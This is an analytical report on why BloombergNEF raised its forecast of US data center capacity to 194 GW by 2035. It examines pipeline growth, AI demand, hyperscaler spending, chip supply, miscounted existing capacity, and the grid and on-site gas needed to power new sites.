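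The design was still unsettled in October. One part of the application describes combined-cycle gas plants, which use waste heat to generate extra electricity, while an attached consultant's report describes reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who leads the nonprofit Grow the Flow, said no existing plant comes close to generating that much power with so little water.

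O'Leary Digital says the project is in pre-development and "not on hold". It has limited the first phase of power generation to 1.5 GW, though people involved in the project have said the total could still reach 9 GW, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Three lawsuits were pending. Stratos adds 1.5 GW, 7.5 GW or 9 GW to the pipeline, depending on which figure a tracker uses. All three figures are for generating capacity, and the data centers would probably draw somewhat less.

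### Who is adding the capacity?

Most of the capacity BNEF has added to its pipeline belongs to companies other than hyperscalers. BNEF expects hyperscaler capacity to triple to 57 GW in 2035, which implies that it was about 19 GW at the end of 2025. That leaves about 28 GW of the national 47 GW for everyone else. Growth to 138 GW would be a 4.9-fold increase, consistent with BNEF's statement that this group's capacity "nearly quintuples".

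| Developer | End of 2025 (estimated) | 2035 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 19 GW | 57 GW | 38 GW |
| All others | 28 GW | 138 GW | 110 GW |

On these figures, developers other than hyperscalers account for about three-quarters of the growth, though hyperscalers are still building quickly. *US Data Center Power Demand Could Reach 194GW by 2035* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists planned Microsoft and Meta facilities among the projects behind the forecast.

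The larger group contains very different companies, including AI developers and computing firms that most people would consider giants. S&P Global (2026) mentions two data centers of Elon Musk's company xAI, in Tennessee and Mississippi, and two that serve the software company Oracle, in Texas and Michigan. In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 GW of battery storage to help power the Michigan site. BNEF does not count xAI or Oracle as hyperscalers. It does not count OpenAI or SB Energy either, so the Ohio campus falls outside the hyperscaler total whether BNEF assigns it to its owner or its tenant.

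That campus also shows how a company with little data center business can announce so much capacity. SB Energy had $2.0 million of data center revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but one tenant has agreed to take most of the site, and a chip supplier with an interest in selling processors will cover much of the risk that the tenant fails to pay. This arrangement lets an AI company get a very large campus without building it, and lets the developer seek loans against the lease and the supplier's guarantee.

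Other newcomers have land and fuel but no tenant. Wood Mackenzie analyst Caitlin Connelly said that entrants "focused on gas supply and land access" were targeting states such as Texas and Utah, and that only a small fraction of their projects were under active development. SemiAnalysis considers speculative megaprojects by inexperienced developers the most likely to be delayed. These projects are also the easiest for trackers to notice, because their developers publicize them.

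### Why are the sites larger and more remote?

Developers are building for customers who want very many processors in one place. BNEF wrote in its December report that data centers were "rapidly scaling in size to meet compute intensity", as quoted by Marshall. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 4,096 of AMD's AI processors would draw about 10 MW, including the equipment around them. At that rate, a 1 GW campus could run about 400,000 processors. Customers also seem to pay more for scale. In late November 2026, Musk wrote that the rental price of "large, coherent blocks of compute" was rising while the price of small amounts was falling. Musk's companies have an interest in this market, but his statement fits developers' plans.

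A site that large is hard to fit near a city. Northern Virginia, long the country's main data center market, is close to saturation, and BNEF found that new projects were moving to central and southern Virginia. In Georgia, developers were moving beyond metropolitan Atlanta as land and power became scarcer. Wood Mackenzie reports that available land is a main attraction of Utah, New Mexico and West Virginia, where developers are planning some of the largest campuses. Texas has the most planned capacity of any state, at nearly 100 GW, followed by Ohio.

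Access to power matters as much as land. BloombergNEF says slow grid connections have led developers to plan their own gas plants so that their data centers can open sooner. A developer that does this needs a gas supply, room for the plant and a state that issues permits quickly, but no longer needs to be near a strong part of the grid. Rural Texas offers all three. In Wood Mackenzie's data, gas accounts for 48% of the capacity at sites that have disclosed plans for their own generation, and renewables and storage account for 38%.

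Building a private power supply also encourages developers to plan large campuses. Much of the cost and effort of a gas pipeline, a transmission line or a major permit is the same whether the site uses 200 MW or 2 GW, so a developer has reason to plan more capacity than its first customer needs. The small first phases in Ohio, Utah and Texas are consistent with this. Announcing the full plan costs little and may help a developer reserve equipment and attract a tenant.

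Some rural sites already have good grid connections. The enrichment plant near Piketon used so much electricity that large transmission lines run to it, and SB Energy says the lines have spare capacity partly because the plant closed. In Texas, BNEF found developers turning former cryptocurrency mines into AI data centers. These sites already have power, and many are closer to cities and fiber-optic cables, so not all developers are moving away from population centers.

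Developers have faced local opposition even on remote land. The Hansel Valley is largely empty, yet residents there objected to Stratos's effects on water and the environment and tried to force a public vote on it. They sued when the county halted their petition, and their case is one of the three still before the courts.

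## What part did demand for AI play?

Demand for AI affects BNEF's base-case forecast only once it has led a developer to plan a site, because the base case counts projects. Most of the data center capacity that developers plan for the near future is for training AI models rather than running finished ones for users, according to S&P Global.

### How demand for AI becomes a planned site

AI companies need processors to train their models and more to serve their customers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and their users, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud providers. When a provider expects more of this business, it orders chips and then has to build or lease data centers with enough power to run them.

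Hyperscalers also rent computing power from **neoclouds**, younger companies that specialize in AI processors. In the six months to March 2026, Arnold tracked such leases that could be worth more than $100 billion in total. Most run for five years, with capacity arriving from 2026, and neoclouds have depended on them to finance new projects. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes another arrangement, in which Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029.

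Some of the 138 GW that BNEF assigns to other developers in 2035 may serve hyperscalers and their AI customers through contracts like these.

### What the technology companies are spending

When BNEF published its 106 GW forecast in December 2025, Barclays estimated that capital expenditure by Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would total about $390 billion that year, 71% more than in 2024, Axios reported. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The table shows what the four hyperscalers then planned to spend in 2026, as compiled by Fitzgerald.

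| Plans for 2026, in $ billion | Microsoft | Meta | Google | Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | over 140 (estimate) | 115–135 | 175–185 | 200 | over 640 |
| As of July | 175 | 130–145 | 195–205 | 220 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 170 | 135–145 | 195–205 | 220 | 720–740 |

Spending plans for 2026 therefore rose by at most 16% between January and July, while BNEF raised its forecast by 52% for 2030 and 83% for 2035. One year's spending is a poor guide to a ten-year forecast, and expectations for later years rose faster. Between August 2025 and February 2026, analysts' estimates of 2027 spending by the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators rose by 56%, according to Arnold. Some of that increase came before BNEF's December forecast, so not all of it was new information for the July forecast.

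Spending has kept growing since. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering data center capacity to it. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

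This spending can't be converted directly into gigawatts of US capacity, because the companies report worldwide totals and Amazon's includes its retail business. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter, and data centers made up the other 35%. If chips become more expensive, spending rises without any new capacity.

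### AI's share of capacity in 2035

In December, BloombergNEF expected AI training and use to take up close to 40% of US data center capacity in 2035, compared with about 12% at the time, according to Energy Connects. In its July summary, BloombergNEF put AI's share at "more than half", although Tom's Hardware reported "nearly half". The table uses 50%.

| Capacity in 2035 | December forecast | July forecast | Increase |
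|---|---|---|---|
| AI training and inference | 42 GW | 97 GW | 55 GW |
| Everything else | 64 GW | 97 GW | 33 GW |
| Total | 106 GW | 194 GW | 88 GW |

On these figures, AI accounts for a little over 60% of the increase. This estimate is rough because all the published shares are approximate. If AI's share was between 38% and 40% in December and between 47% and 55% in July, AI accounted for 49 to 66 GW of the increase.

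BNEF's categories are a bigger problem. In July it ranked colocation second after AI, but a colocation hall can be full of AI servers. The December figures also suggest that BNEF's AI category is narrow, since they put AI at 12% of the 40 GW then in operation, or about 5 GW. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including power for servers, networking and cooling. Even if only half of those chips were in the United States and some of them were not yet running, the ones in use would probably have needed well over 5 GW. The 33 GW for "everything else" therefore probably includes some AI.

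A larger AI share should also raise energy use, because AI data centers tend to have higher utilization rates than others.

### The AI-chip scenario

BloombergNEF based its higher projection on a forecast of AI chip sales from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research service for investors, and calculated how much data center power those chips would need. It estimates that up to 325 GW would be added worldwide between 2023 and 2033 "if there were no other constraints", including 207 GW (64%) in the United States.

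The scenario isn't part of the 83% increase, but it shows that expected chip sales could support much more construction than BNEF forecasts. The scenario exceeds the base case by 42 GW in 2030, according to Utility Dive, and by 63 GW in 2033. BNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints.

#### Is 207 GW total capacity or added capacity?

Utility Dive reported that there could be "207 GW of U.S. data center demand by 2033", which most readers would take as a national total. BNEF's wording suggests that 207 GW is only the capacity added since 2023. The base case could be used to test this, although BNEF's public summary gives no base-case figure for 2033.

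The base case for 2033 is 207 GW minus the gap of 63 GW, or 144 GW. This is total US capacity if 207 GW is a national total, but if 207 GW is added capacity, the 144 GW is on top of whatever was operating in 2023. BNEF put US capacity at almost 35 GW in 2024, so the table uses an assumed 28 GW for 2023. In that case, the base case would be about 172 GW in 2033.

| | If 207 GW is total capacity | If 207 GW is added capacity |
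|---|---|---|
| Base case in 2033 | 144 GW | 172 GW |
| Base-case growth, 2031–2033 | 9 GW a year | 18 GW a year |
| Base-case growth, 2034–2035 | 25 GW a year | 11 GW a year |
| Growth in the AI-chip scenario, 2031–2033 | 16 GW a year | 25 GW a year |

Both scenarios make more sense if 207 GW is added capacity rather than a total. The base case grows by about 14 GW a year from the end of 2025 to 2030. If 207 GW were a total, that growth would have to drop to 9 GW a year and then almost triple, for no obvious reason. If it is added capacity, growth speeds up and then eases, as it might when a list of known projects begins to run out. The AI-chip scenario grows by about 23 GW a year up to 2030, assuming it starts from actual capacity at the end of 2025. If 207 GW were a total, that growth would then slow sharply.

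A figure for worldwide energy use also suggests that the 325 GW is added capacity and that the 207 GW is part of it. IT之家's *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's coverage, gives 1,935 TWh of additional demand by 2033 if AI use keeps growing quickly. Running 325 GW at 68% utilization would use almost exactly that much, and BNEF's December forecast for the United States had utilization reaching 69%. The energy figure comes from a secondhand source.

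The AI-chip scenario implies total US capacity of at least 235 GW in 2033, counting the 28 GW assumed for 2023. The total would be higher if it included servers not used for AI. BloombergNEF notes that the real shortfall is also larger than 63 GW, because that figure is the difference between the needs of AI servers alone and a base case that covers every kind of data center. If half of the base case in 2033 is for AI, the shortfall for AI servers is about 120 GW, or less if many of them are in colocation halls.

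#### How the gap could close

BNEF lists four ways the gap could close, and only one of them would raise US capacity above the base case.

- **Faster replacement.** Operators could retire old chips sooner and put new ones in the same buildings, so that fewer of the new chips need a new site.
- **More chips abroad.** To close the whole gap this way, the US share of the added capacity would have to fall from 64% to 44%.
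- **Fewer purchases.** Sales of chips for US data centers would have to be about 30% lower than in the scenario.
- **Faster construction.** Developers would have to add about 8 GW a year until 2033, on top of roughly 16 GW a year in the base case.

BNEF's November forecast of 2,354 TWh worldwide in 2035 is also well below the AI-chip scenario. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) describes that figure as almost four times current use, which implies an increase of about 1,750 TWh from data centers of all kinds. The AI-chip scenario adds more than that from AI servers alone, and does so two years earlier.

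### Can chipmakers supply enough?

A year before BNEF published the scenario, the consulting firm London Economics International used chip supply to argue that US forecasts were too high. Its report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), compared the load that grid operators and utilities expected with the number of chips the world could make.

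London Economics added up published data center forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low case where there was one. Together, the forecasts showed growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030. London Economics then estimated that each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, would draw a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and more than 1,750 watts by 2030. At those wattages, the expected load would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

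For supply, it started with the 3.85 million data center processors that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and assumed that output would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, reaching 7.9 million in 2030. Its growth rates imply about 39 million chips over the six years:

*39 million chips × about 1.6 kilowatts per chip ≈ 63 GW*

The United States would therefore need 57 of the world's 63 GW, or 90%. London Economics called this unrealistic because the country accounted for less than half of global chip demand.

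In December 2025, Utility Dive cited this argument in its coverage of BNEF's 106 GW forecast. That forecast projected that US capacity would grow by about 43 GW from 2024 to 2030, equal to 68% of the chip supply London Economics expected. The July forecast projects growth of about 83 GW over the same period, which is more than the entire expected supply, although not all of that capacity is for AI.

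#### What happened to chip output

London Economics assumed that chip output would rise by 19% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, but AI chip sales have grown much faster. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $115.3 billion in the next. It was $131.4 billion in the first three quarters of the year after that. Some of this growth may reflect higher prices, but newer chips also tend to draw more power.

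London Economics took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, including one by the consulting firm Deloitte. In its next annual outlook, Deloitte predicted that AI chips would bring in almost $500 billion in 2026, about half of the industry's revenue, but make up less than 0.2% of the chips sold. Because AI chips are such a small share of units, their output can multiply while total chip output barely changes.

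London Economics also assumed, too generously, that all 3.85 million processors shipped in 2023 were large AI chips. Nvidia had sold only about 4 million of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Many of the processors in the 2023 count must therefore have been smaller and drawn less power.

By the end of 2025, these errors had partly offset each other. London Economics' figures imply that the chips made from 2023 to 2025 would need about 20 GW, compared with Epoch AI's 30 GW for all chips sold as of 2025. Some of the difference arises because Epoch AI multiplies the chips' own power by 2.5 to cover other equipment, while London Economics' assumptions amount to multiplying it by about 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips' own power at more than 10 GW.

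The projections for 2030 are much further apart. In BNEF's AI-chip scenario, the United States adds about 130 GW between 2023 and 2030, roughly twice what London Economics thought the world could supply from 2025 to 2030. Latitude Media reported that BNEF also found more than enough chip manufacturing under way to meet demand. The 90% figure is therefore out of date, though chips could still delay projects in the next few years. The International Energy Agency reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that supplies of advanced chips had tightened over the past year. London Economics also argued that developers request power for the same project in several places, and that argument does not depend on chip supply.

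### Could demand for AI fall short?

Chips are becoming more efficient, so the same amount of AI use could require less power. The energy analyst Amory Lovins raised this possibility as a risk for investors in new gas plants at BNEF's summit in January 2026, Energy Connects reported. So far, developers have used the gains mostly to do more computing. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) describes better chip design as reducing power demand while a commercial and geopolitical race to maximize total computing power increases it. Individual chips are not drawing less power either. London Economics International found that AI chips did more calculations per watt between 2016 and 2024, but the power they drew per square millimeter of silicon still rose by about 3% a year.

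Efficiency reduces the need for data centers only if use grows more slowly than efficiency improves. Meta told investors in October that its AI agent, Muse, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Muse then handles ten times as much work, Meta saves little. Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending plan in the same quarter, so it evidently doesn't expect efficiency to reduce its need for capacity soon.

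How much AI use can grow depends on what customers will pay. Inside Climate News argued in July that there was little evidence of a sustainable business model behind the forecasts, and cited an AdWeek report that OpenAI would miss its advertising revenue target by about 90%. Arnold was more optimistic, citing reported gross margins of 30–40% at OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that companies can sell AI services at a profit. But gross margin excludes the cost of research and training new models, so a company with a healthy margin can still lose a lot of money.

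The cloud providers' October results support both views. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. But Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its earnings and revenue missed analysts' expectations, Chittum reported. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow (the money left after operating costs and capital expenditure) was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, 70% less than a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If the companies keep raising their spending faster than their income, they will have to borrow more or lease more from others.

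Some of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to Fitzgerald. Contracts like these make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they offer less assurance about the 2030s. A five-year neocloud lease that starts in 2026 ends in 2031, while Alphabet expects its data centers to last between seven and 40 years. Much of the growth that BNEF added for the years after 2030 will need customers who have not yet signed a lease.

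## How much of the extra 88 GW does each cause explain?

Some of the 88 GW was already running when BNEF published its December forecast. In its July report, BNEF wrote that it had "underestimated installed data-center capacity in 2025", according to Utility Dive. Capacity at the end of that year was 47 GW, 16% more than the roughly 40.5 GW BNEF had expected, a difference of about 6.5 GW. Almost every region had more capacity than expected. The estimate for Texas was furthest off, but Texas accounts for only 1.5 GW of the difference.

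### An error in counting

Most of the 6.5 GW error was probably a miscount of data centers already in operation. BNEF published the forecast on 1 December, and developers cannot have opened 6.5 GW of unexpected capacity in the last month of 2025, since BNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data centers in a whole year. BNEF may have stopped collecting data some months earlier, but even four months at the record pace would add only about 3 GW, and the forecast presumably allowed for some growth.

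BNEF's figure for 2024 was probably too low as well, unless it measures connections differently from capacity. Kou and Limandibhratha put US capacity at almost 35 GW that year. If that figure was right, more than 12 GW opened in 2025, which again exceeds the record for grid connections. Data centers that bypass the grid explain little of the difference because, according to Latitude Media, developers had built only one by July 2026.

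In December, BNEF forecast that Texas would reach 14 GW in 2035, Axios (2025) reported. That was 6.6 GW more than the 7.4 GW BNEF expected at the end of 2025. After the correction, 1.5 GW of that growth, or almost a quarter, turned out to exist already by the end of 2025.

### Why nobody has a complete count

No federal survey yet covers every US data center. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects US energy statistics, began piloting one in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. Companies could decline, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the pilots covered only a fraction of US data centers. In a letter to Warren and Senator Josh Hawley, the EIA administrator called the pilots a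 necessary step toward a mandatory national survey.

The agency proposed that survey on 27 November 2026. About 1,400 respondents would have to report each year on data centers of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned start. It also reports that the proposal defines a data center as a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that houses computing equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count as a data center.

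For now, private trackers draw these lines themselves and compile their counts from announcements, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much judgment this takes. When Epoch AI doesn't know a site's capacity, it counts the cooling units visible from above and estimates how much heat they can remove. Where another figure was available for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

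Epoch AI also misses sites, because many data centers below 100 MW attract no attention and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the share could be from 30% to 79%.

Firms that track data centers disagree even about how much capacity is under construction. Sightline Climate estimated that about 12 GW of US capacity should open in 2026 and that only about 5 GW of it was under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) reply in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing dataset, though it also checks its count against satellite images.

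Estimates of existing capacity differ by a factor of two. The table compares BNEF's estimate with two others. Utility Dive took one from Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker. The other is by S&P Global's 451 Research division and appears in S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The 451 Research figure for 2024 is calculated from its 25% growth rate.

| | 2024 | 2025 | What it covers |
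|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom Energy | about 25 GW | – | Operating data centers |
| BNEF | almost 35 GW | 47 GW | Probably whole sites |
| 451 Research | about 52 GW | 64.4 GW | Grid power for whole sites, including cryptocurrency mines |

Bloom Energy's figure is close to the 23 GW of IT capacity that BNEF's Factbook gave for March 2025, so it may leave out cooling. The national gap between BNEF and 451 Research is 17 GW, more than twice the size of BNEF's correction. Cryptocurrency mines account for some of that gap, but the two firms probably also count ordinary data centers differently. 451 Research's figures imply about 13 GW in Virginia alone at the end of 2025, while BNEF has about 16 GW in all of PJM.

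451 Research's forecast was also too low. In June 2025 it expected 58 GW by the end of the year, 6.4 GW below its later estimate. It made that forecast six months before the end of the year, while BNEF made its own one month before, so unexpected growth could explain much more of 451 Research's error than of BNEF's.

### The increase by period

The December forecast works out at about 40.5 GW for 2025, 77.6 GW for 2030 and 106 GW for 2035. The July figures for the same years are 47, 118 and 194 GW. Within each forecast, subtracting each figure from the next gives the growth BNEF expected in that period.

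| | Capacity at end of 2025 | Growth 2025–2030 | Growth 2030–2035 | Capacity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December forecast | 40.5 GW | 37.1 GW | 28.4 GW | 106 GW |
| July forecast | 47 GW | 71 GW | 76 GW | 194 GW |
| Difference | 6.5 GW | 33.9 GW | 47.6 GW | 88 GW |
| Share of the increase | 7% | 39% | 54% | 100% |

BNEF's previous revision, in December, was split in much the same way, with roughly half of the 28 GW added to the 2035 forecast coming from growth after 2030. The National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Data Centers May Need Even More Power* reports that this revision raised the 2030 figure by 21%, which implies that the April figure was about 64 GW.

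BNEF's forecast has changed most for the early 2030s. In April 2025, BNEF expected about 14 GW of growth between 2030 and 2035. It raised that to 28 GW in December 2025 and 76 GW in July 2026, more than five times the April figure. Expected growth from 2024 to 2030 slightly less than tripled over the same period. This fits BNEF's remark that early-stage projects mostly affect the end of its forecast.

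The 6.5 GW is probably an upper limit on what the miscount explains. Suppose BNEF had listed a 500 MW data center as under construction when it had already opened. Correcting the mistake raises the 2025 figure by 500 MW but hardly changes the 2035 figure, which already included the site. Only a site missing from the list adds its full capacity to the 2035 total. If many of the miscounted data centers were listed as unfinished, new projects and changed assumptions must explain more of the 88 GW than the table shows.

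BNEF describes its base case as a model of projects, so it has no obvious reason to scale up future growth because of the miscount. The miscount would matter more in a forecast that applied a growth rate to existing capacity. In that case, raising the December forecast by 16% throughout would add 17 GW in 2035, bringing the total to 123 GW.

### Why 88 out of 101 is not a completion rate

The pipeline grew by 101 GW and the 2035 forecast by 88 GW, but the two figures do not cover the same projects, so their ratio of 87% is not the share of the new capacity that BNEF expects developers to finish.

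Up to 6.5 GW of the 88 GW comes from data centers that were already open and so are not in the pipeline. The 101 GW is also the pipeline's net growth. At the average pace in the July forecast, about 9 GW of data centers would have opened and left the pipeline between December and July, so at least 110 GW must have entered it. These two adjustments alone lower the apparent rate from 87% to 74%.

Projects already on the list in December can also raise the forecast. When an early-stage project becomes a committed one, BNEF probably gives it a better chance of completion. If that chance rose from 30% to 60% for 50 GW of such projects, the forecast would gain 15 GW. Shorter development times would also raise the forecast by bringing forward already listed projects that BNEF had expected to open after 2035.

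The 88 GW and the 101 GW may not be comparable, because the headline forecasts appear to cover whole sites, while the 101 GW may count only IT capacity, as the Factbook's pipeline figures do. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a whole site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT capacity if a hyperscaler runs it and 1.4 times otherwise. At those ratios, 101 GW of IT capacity would equal 121 to 141 GW of whole-site capacity, and 88 GW would be 62% to 73% of that.

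### Applying a historical abandonment rate

Brandsaas and colleagues found that developers abandoned 33% of planned data centers. If the same share of the 101 GW fails, 68 GW remains. Adding the full 6.5 GW for the miscount explains about 74 GW of the increase and leaves 14 GW unexplained. The table shows how much this result depends on the abandonment rate. The 20% and 45% are roughly the lowest and highest annual rates in the Federal Reserve data. The 57% is the share of Ohio Power's demand pipeline lost after the company began requiring financial commitments, based on figures from BloombergNEF.

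| Share of new capacity that fails | Left from 101 GW | With 6.5 GW for the miscount | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 GW | 87 GW | 1 GW |
| 33% | 68 GW | 74 GW | 14 GW |
| 45% | 56 GW | 62 GW | 26 GW |
| 57% | 44 GW | 50 GW | 38 GW |

These rates are illustrative and do not come from BNEF. At 33%, any of these could account for the unexplained 14 GW: older projects that moved closer to construction, shorter development times, or an allowance for projects not yet announced. The choice of measure could also explain it. If the 101 GW is IT capacity, the surviving two-thirds would be 81 to 95 GW of whole-site capacity, which together with the miscount would cover the entire 88 GW.

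But 68 GW could also be too high, because the 33% is a share of projects rather than gigawatts and comes from plans that were probably more advanced than BNEF's. The calculation assumes that every surviving project opens at full size by the end of 2035. A project begun in July 2026 would meet that date with about a year to spare at BNEF's average pace for developers other than hyperscalers. If a fifth of the surviving capacity opened after 2035, the unexplained part would roughly double, to 27 GW.

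### Which causes can be separated?

BNEF named the growth of the pipeline as the biggest cause, but it did not rank the others or give a figure in gigawatts for any cause.

| Possible cause | BNEF's public account | Estimate from public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the pipeline | The biggest cause | 44 to 81 GW in the illustration above |
| Undercount of 2025 capacity | Acknowledged, not ranked | Up to 6.5 GW |
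| Shorter development times | Affect the forecast, not ranked | None possible |
| Older projects moving closer to construction | Not mentioned | None possible |
| Changed build rates | Not mentioned | None possible |
| Allowance for unannounced projects | Not mentioned | None possible |

The table omits larger projects and demand for AI because they help explain why the pipeline grew. AI accounts for perhaps 60% of the added capacity, but much of that is already counted in the first row. The December forecast did not break capacity down by type of developer, so the increase cannot be divided that way.

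BNEF could measure each cause's contribution by rerunning its December model and replacing one input at a time with the July version, but the results would depend on the order of the replacements. Suppose a pipeline doubles from 100 GW to 200 GW while the share of it expected to open by 2035 rises from 50% to 60%. The forecast then rises by 70 GW, from 50 GW to 120 GW. If BNEF changed the pipeline first, it would attribute 50 GW of the increase to new projects and 20 GW to the higher share. If it changed the share first, those figures would be 60 GW and 10 GW.

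## What has to happen for 194 GW to be built?

To go from 47 GW to 194 GW in ten years, the United States has to add 147 GW of data centers, or almost 15 GW a year. BloombergNEF estimates that the record for new grid connections is 10 GW in one year. The forecast therefore depends on faster connections, on data centers with their own power plants, or on both.

### Can utilities connect enough of them?

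At 10 GW a year, utilities would connect 100 GW by the end of 2035. The other 47 GW would need on-site gas. BNEF's figure is 48 GW, probably because of rounding. The table shows how much the need for on-site gas depends on the pace of connections.

| Connected to the grid each year | Connected in ten years | Left for on-site gas | Share of the 124 GW of on-site gas announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 GW | 71 GW | 76 GW | 61% |
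| 10 GW | 100 GW | 47 GW | 38% |
| 12 GW | 120 GW | 27 GW | 22% |
| 14.7 GW | 147 GW | 0 GW | 0% |

The 7.1 GW in the top row comes from press coverage of the same BNEF study. Tom's Hardware reported that it was the record for one year and that this pace would leave a 19 GW shortfall even after counting on-site gas. Oladimeji also mentions a 19 GW gap. Neither number appears in BNEF's public summary.

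The different records can explain the whole disagreement. If utilities connected 7.1 GW a year, they would leave 76 GW unconnected. A remaining shortfall of 19 GW therefore implies that BNEF expected on-site gas to supply about 57 GW. If utilities connected 10 GW a year and on-site gas still supplied 57 GW, supply would exceed the base case by 10 GW.

BNEF may have raised its estimate of the record when it corrected its count of existing capacity. Its Factbook, published before BNEF found that it had undercounted, showed growth of about 7 GW in 2025. Alternatively, 7.1 GW could be IT capacity and 10 GW could be the same connections measured as whole sites. Multiplying 7.1 GW by 1.4, Epoch AI's ratio for developers other than hyperscalers, gives about 10 GW. The 10 GW figure is safer because BNEF published it directly.

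The past record depended partly on how many data centers were ready to connect, so utilities may be able to exceed it. If they connected 10 GW in 2026 and increased that amount by 1 GW each year, they would connect 145 GW by the end of 2035, almost the entire increase.

Even that steady improvement would be hard to achieve. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that waits for a grid connection have reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. One small component of large transformers takes three to five years to arrive, and Hitachi Energy does not expect its new South Boston plant to start operating until 2028.

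In its November report, BloombergNEF found that most policies meant to speed up connections are too new to evaluate. Some utilities offer earlier connections to data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is short. Others require developers to add new generation to the grid to offset their data centers' use.

The grid also needs enough power plants to serve the data centers it connects. Bank of America estimates that the United States could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, while regulated utilities expect to add only about 93 GW, according to Utility Dive. Independent power companies and data center developers would have to build much of the rest.

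### How much on-site gas is real?

Developers have announced far more than 48 GW of gas plants. BNEF counted 124 GW in July and could match 56% of it, or about 69 GW, to a target date. It describes another 50 GW as speculative, with no timeline. Oladimeji reports more than 7.5 GW under construction and more than 60 GW in preconstruction, which together come close to the 69 GW with target dates.

To reach 48 GW, developers would have to finish everything under construction and about two-thirds of the capacity in preconstruction. Roughly two-thirds of planned data centers have gone ahead in the past, but on-site gas plants have almost no track record. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March BNEF found only 2 GW of on-site gas capacity operating at data centers worldwide.

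Much of the on-site gas capacity would have to be built early. BNEF expects 71 GW of data centers to open between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. At the record pace, utilities would connect 50 GW of that. The remaining 21 GW is nearly three times the on-site gas capacity under construction. Latitude Media reported that most of the gas projects had not named an equipment supplier by July, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe waits of several years for turbines.

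The 48 GW is probably also too low, because it is based on one gigawatt of gas for each gigawatt of data centers, with no spare generators. With one spare for every five in use, 48 GW of data centers would need about 58 GW of generators.

Many developers plan to use gas only until they get a grid connection, and BNEF expects most data centers to have one eventually. But a campus that switches to the grid uses part of that year's 10 GW of connections, leaving less for new sites. At the record pace of grid connections, about 48 GW of data centers would still depend on gas in 2035.

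#### Problems at early sites

According to Latitude Media, BNEF noted that two advanced gas-powered projects, Stargate Abilene (a Texas campus backed by Oracle) and Colossus 1 in Memphis, had "reported performance challenges after energizing". BNEF took this as a sign that some capacity may need longer to reach full output. If so, a data center could count as open before it has enough power to run all its servers.

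The only fully off-grid data center built by July was SpaceX's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which uses gas turbines and batteries. It opened in record time, partly because it ran dozens of gas generators without permits. Few developers can plan on doing the same. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus said that a private power system on this scale requires very specialized electrical work that too few people can do.

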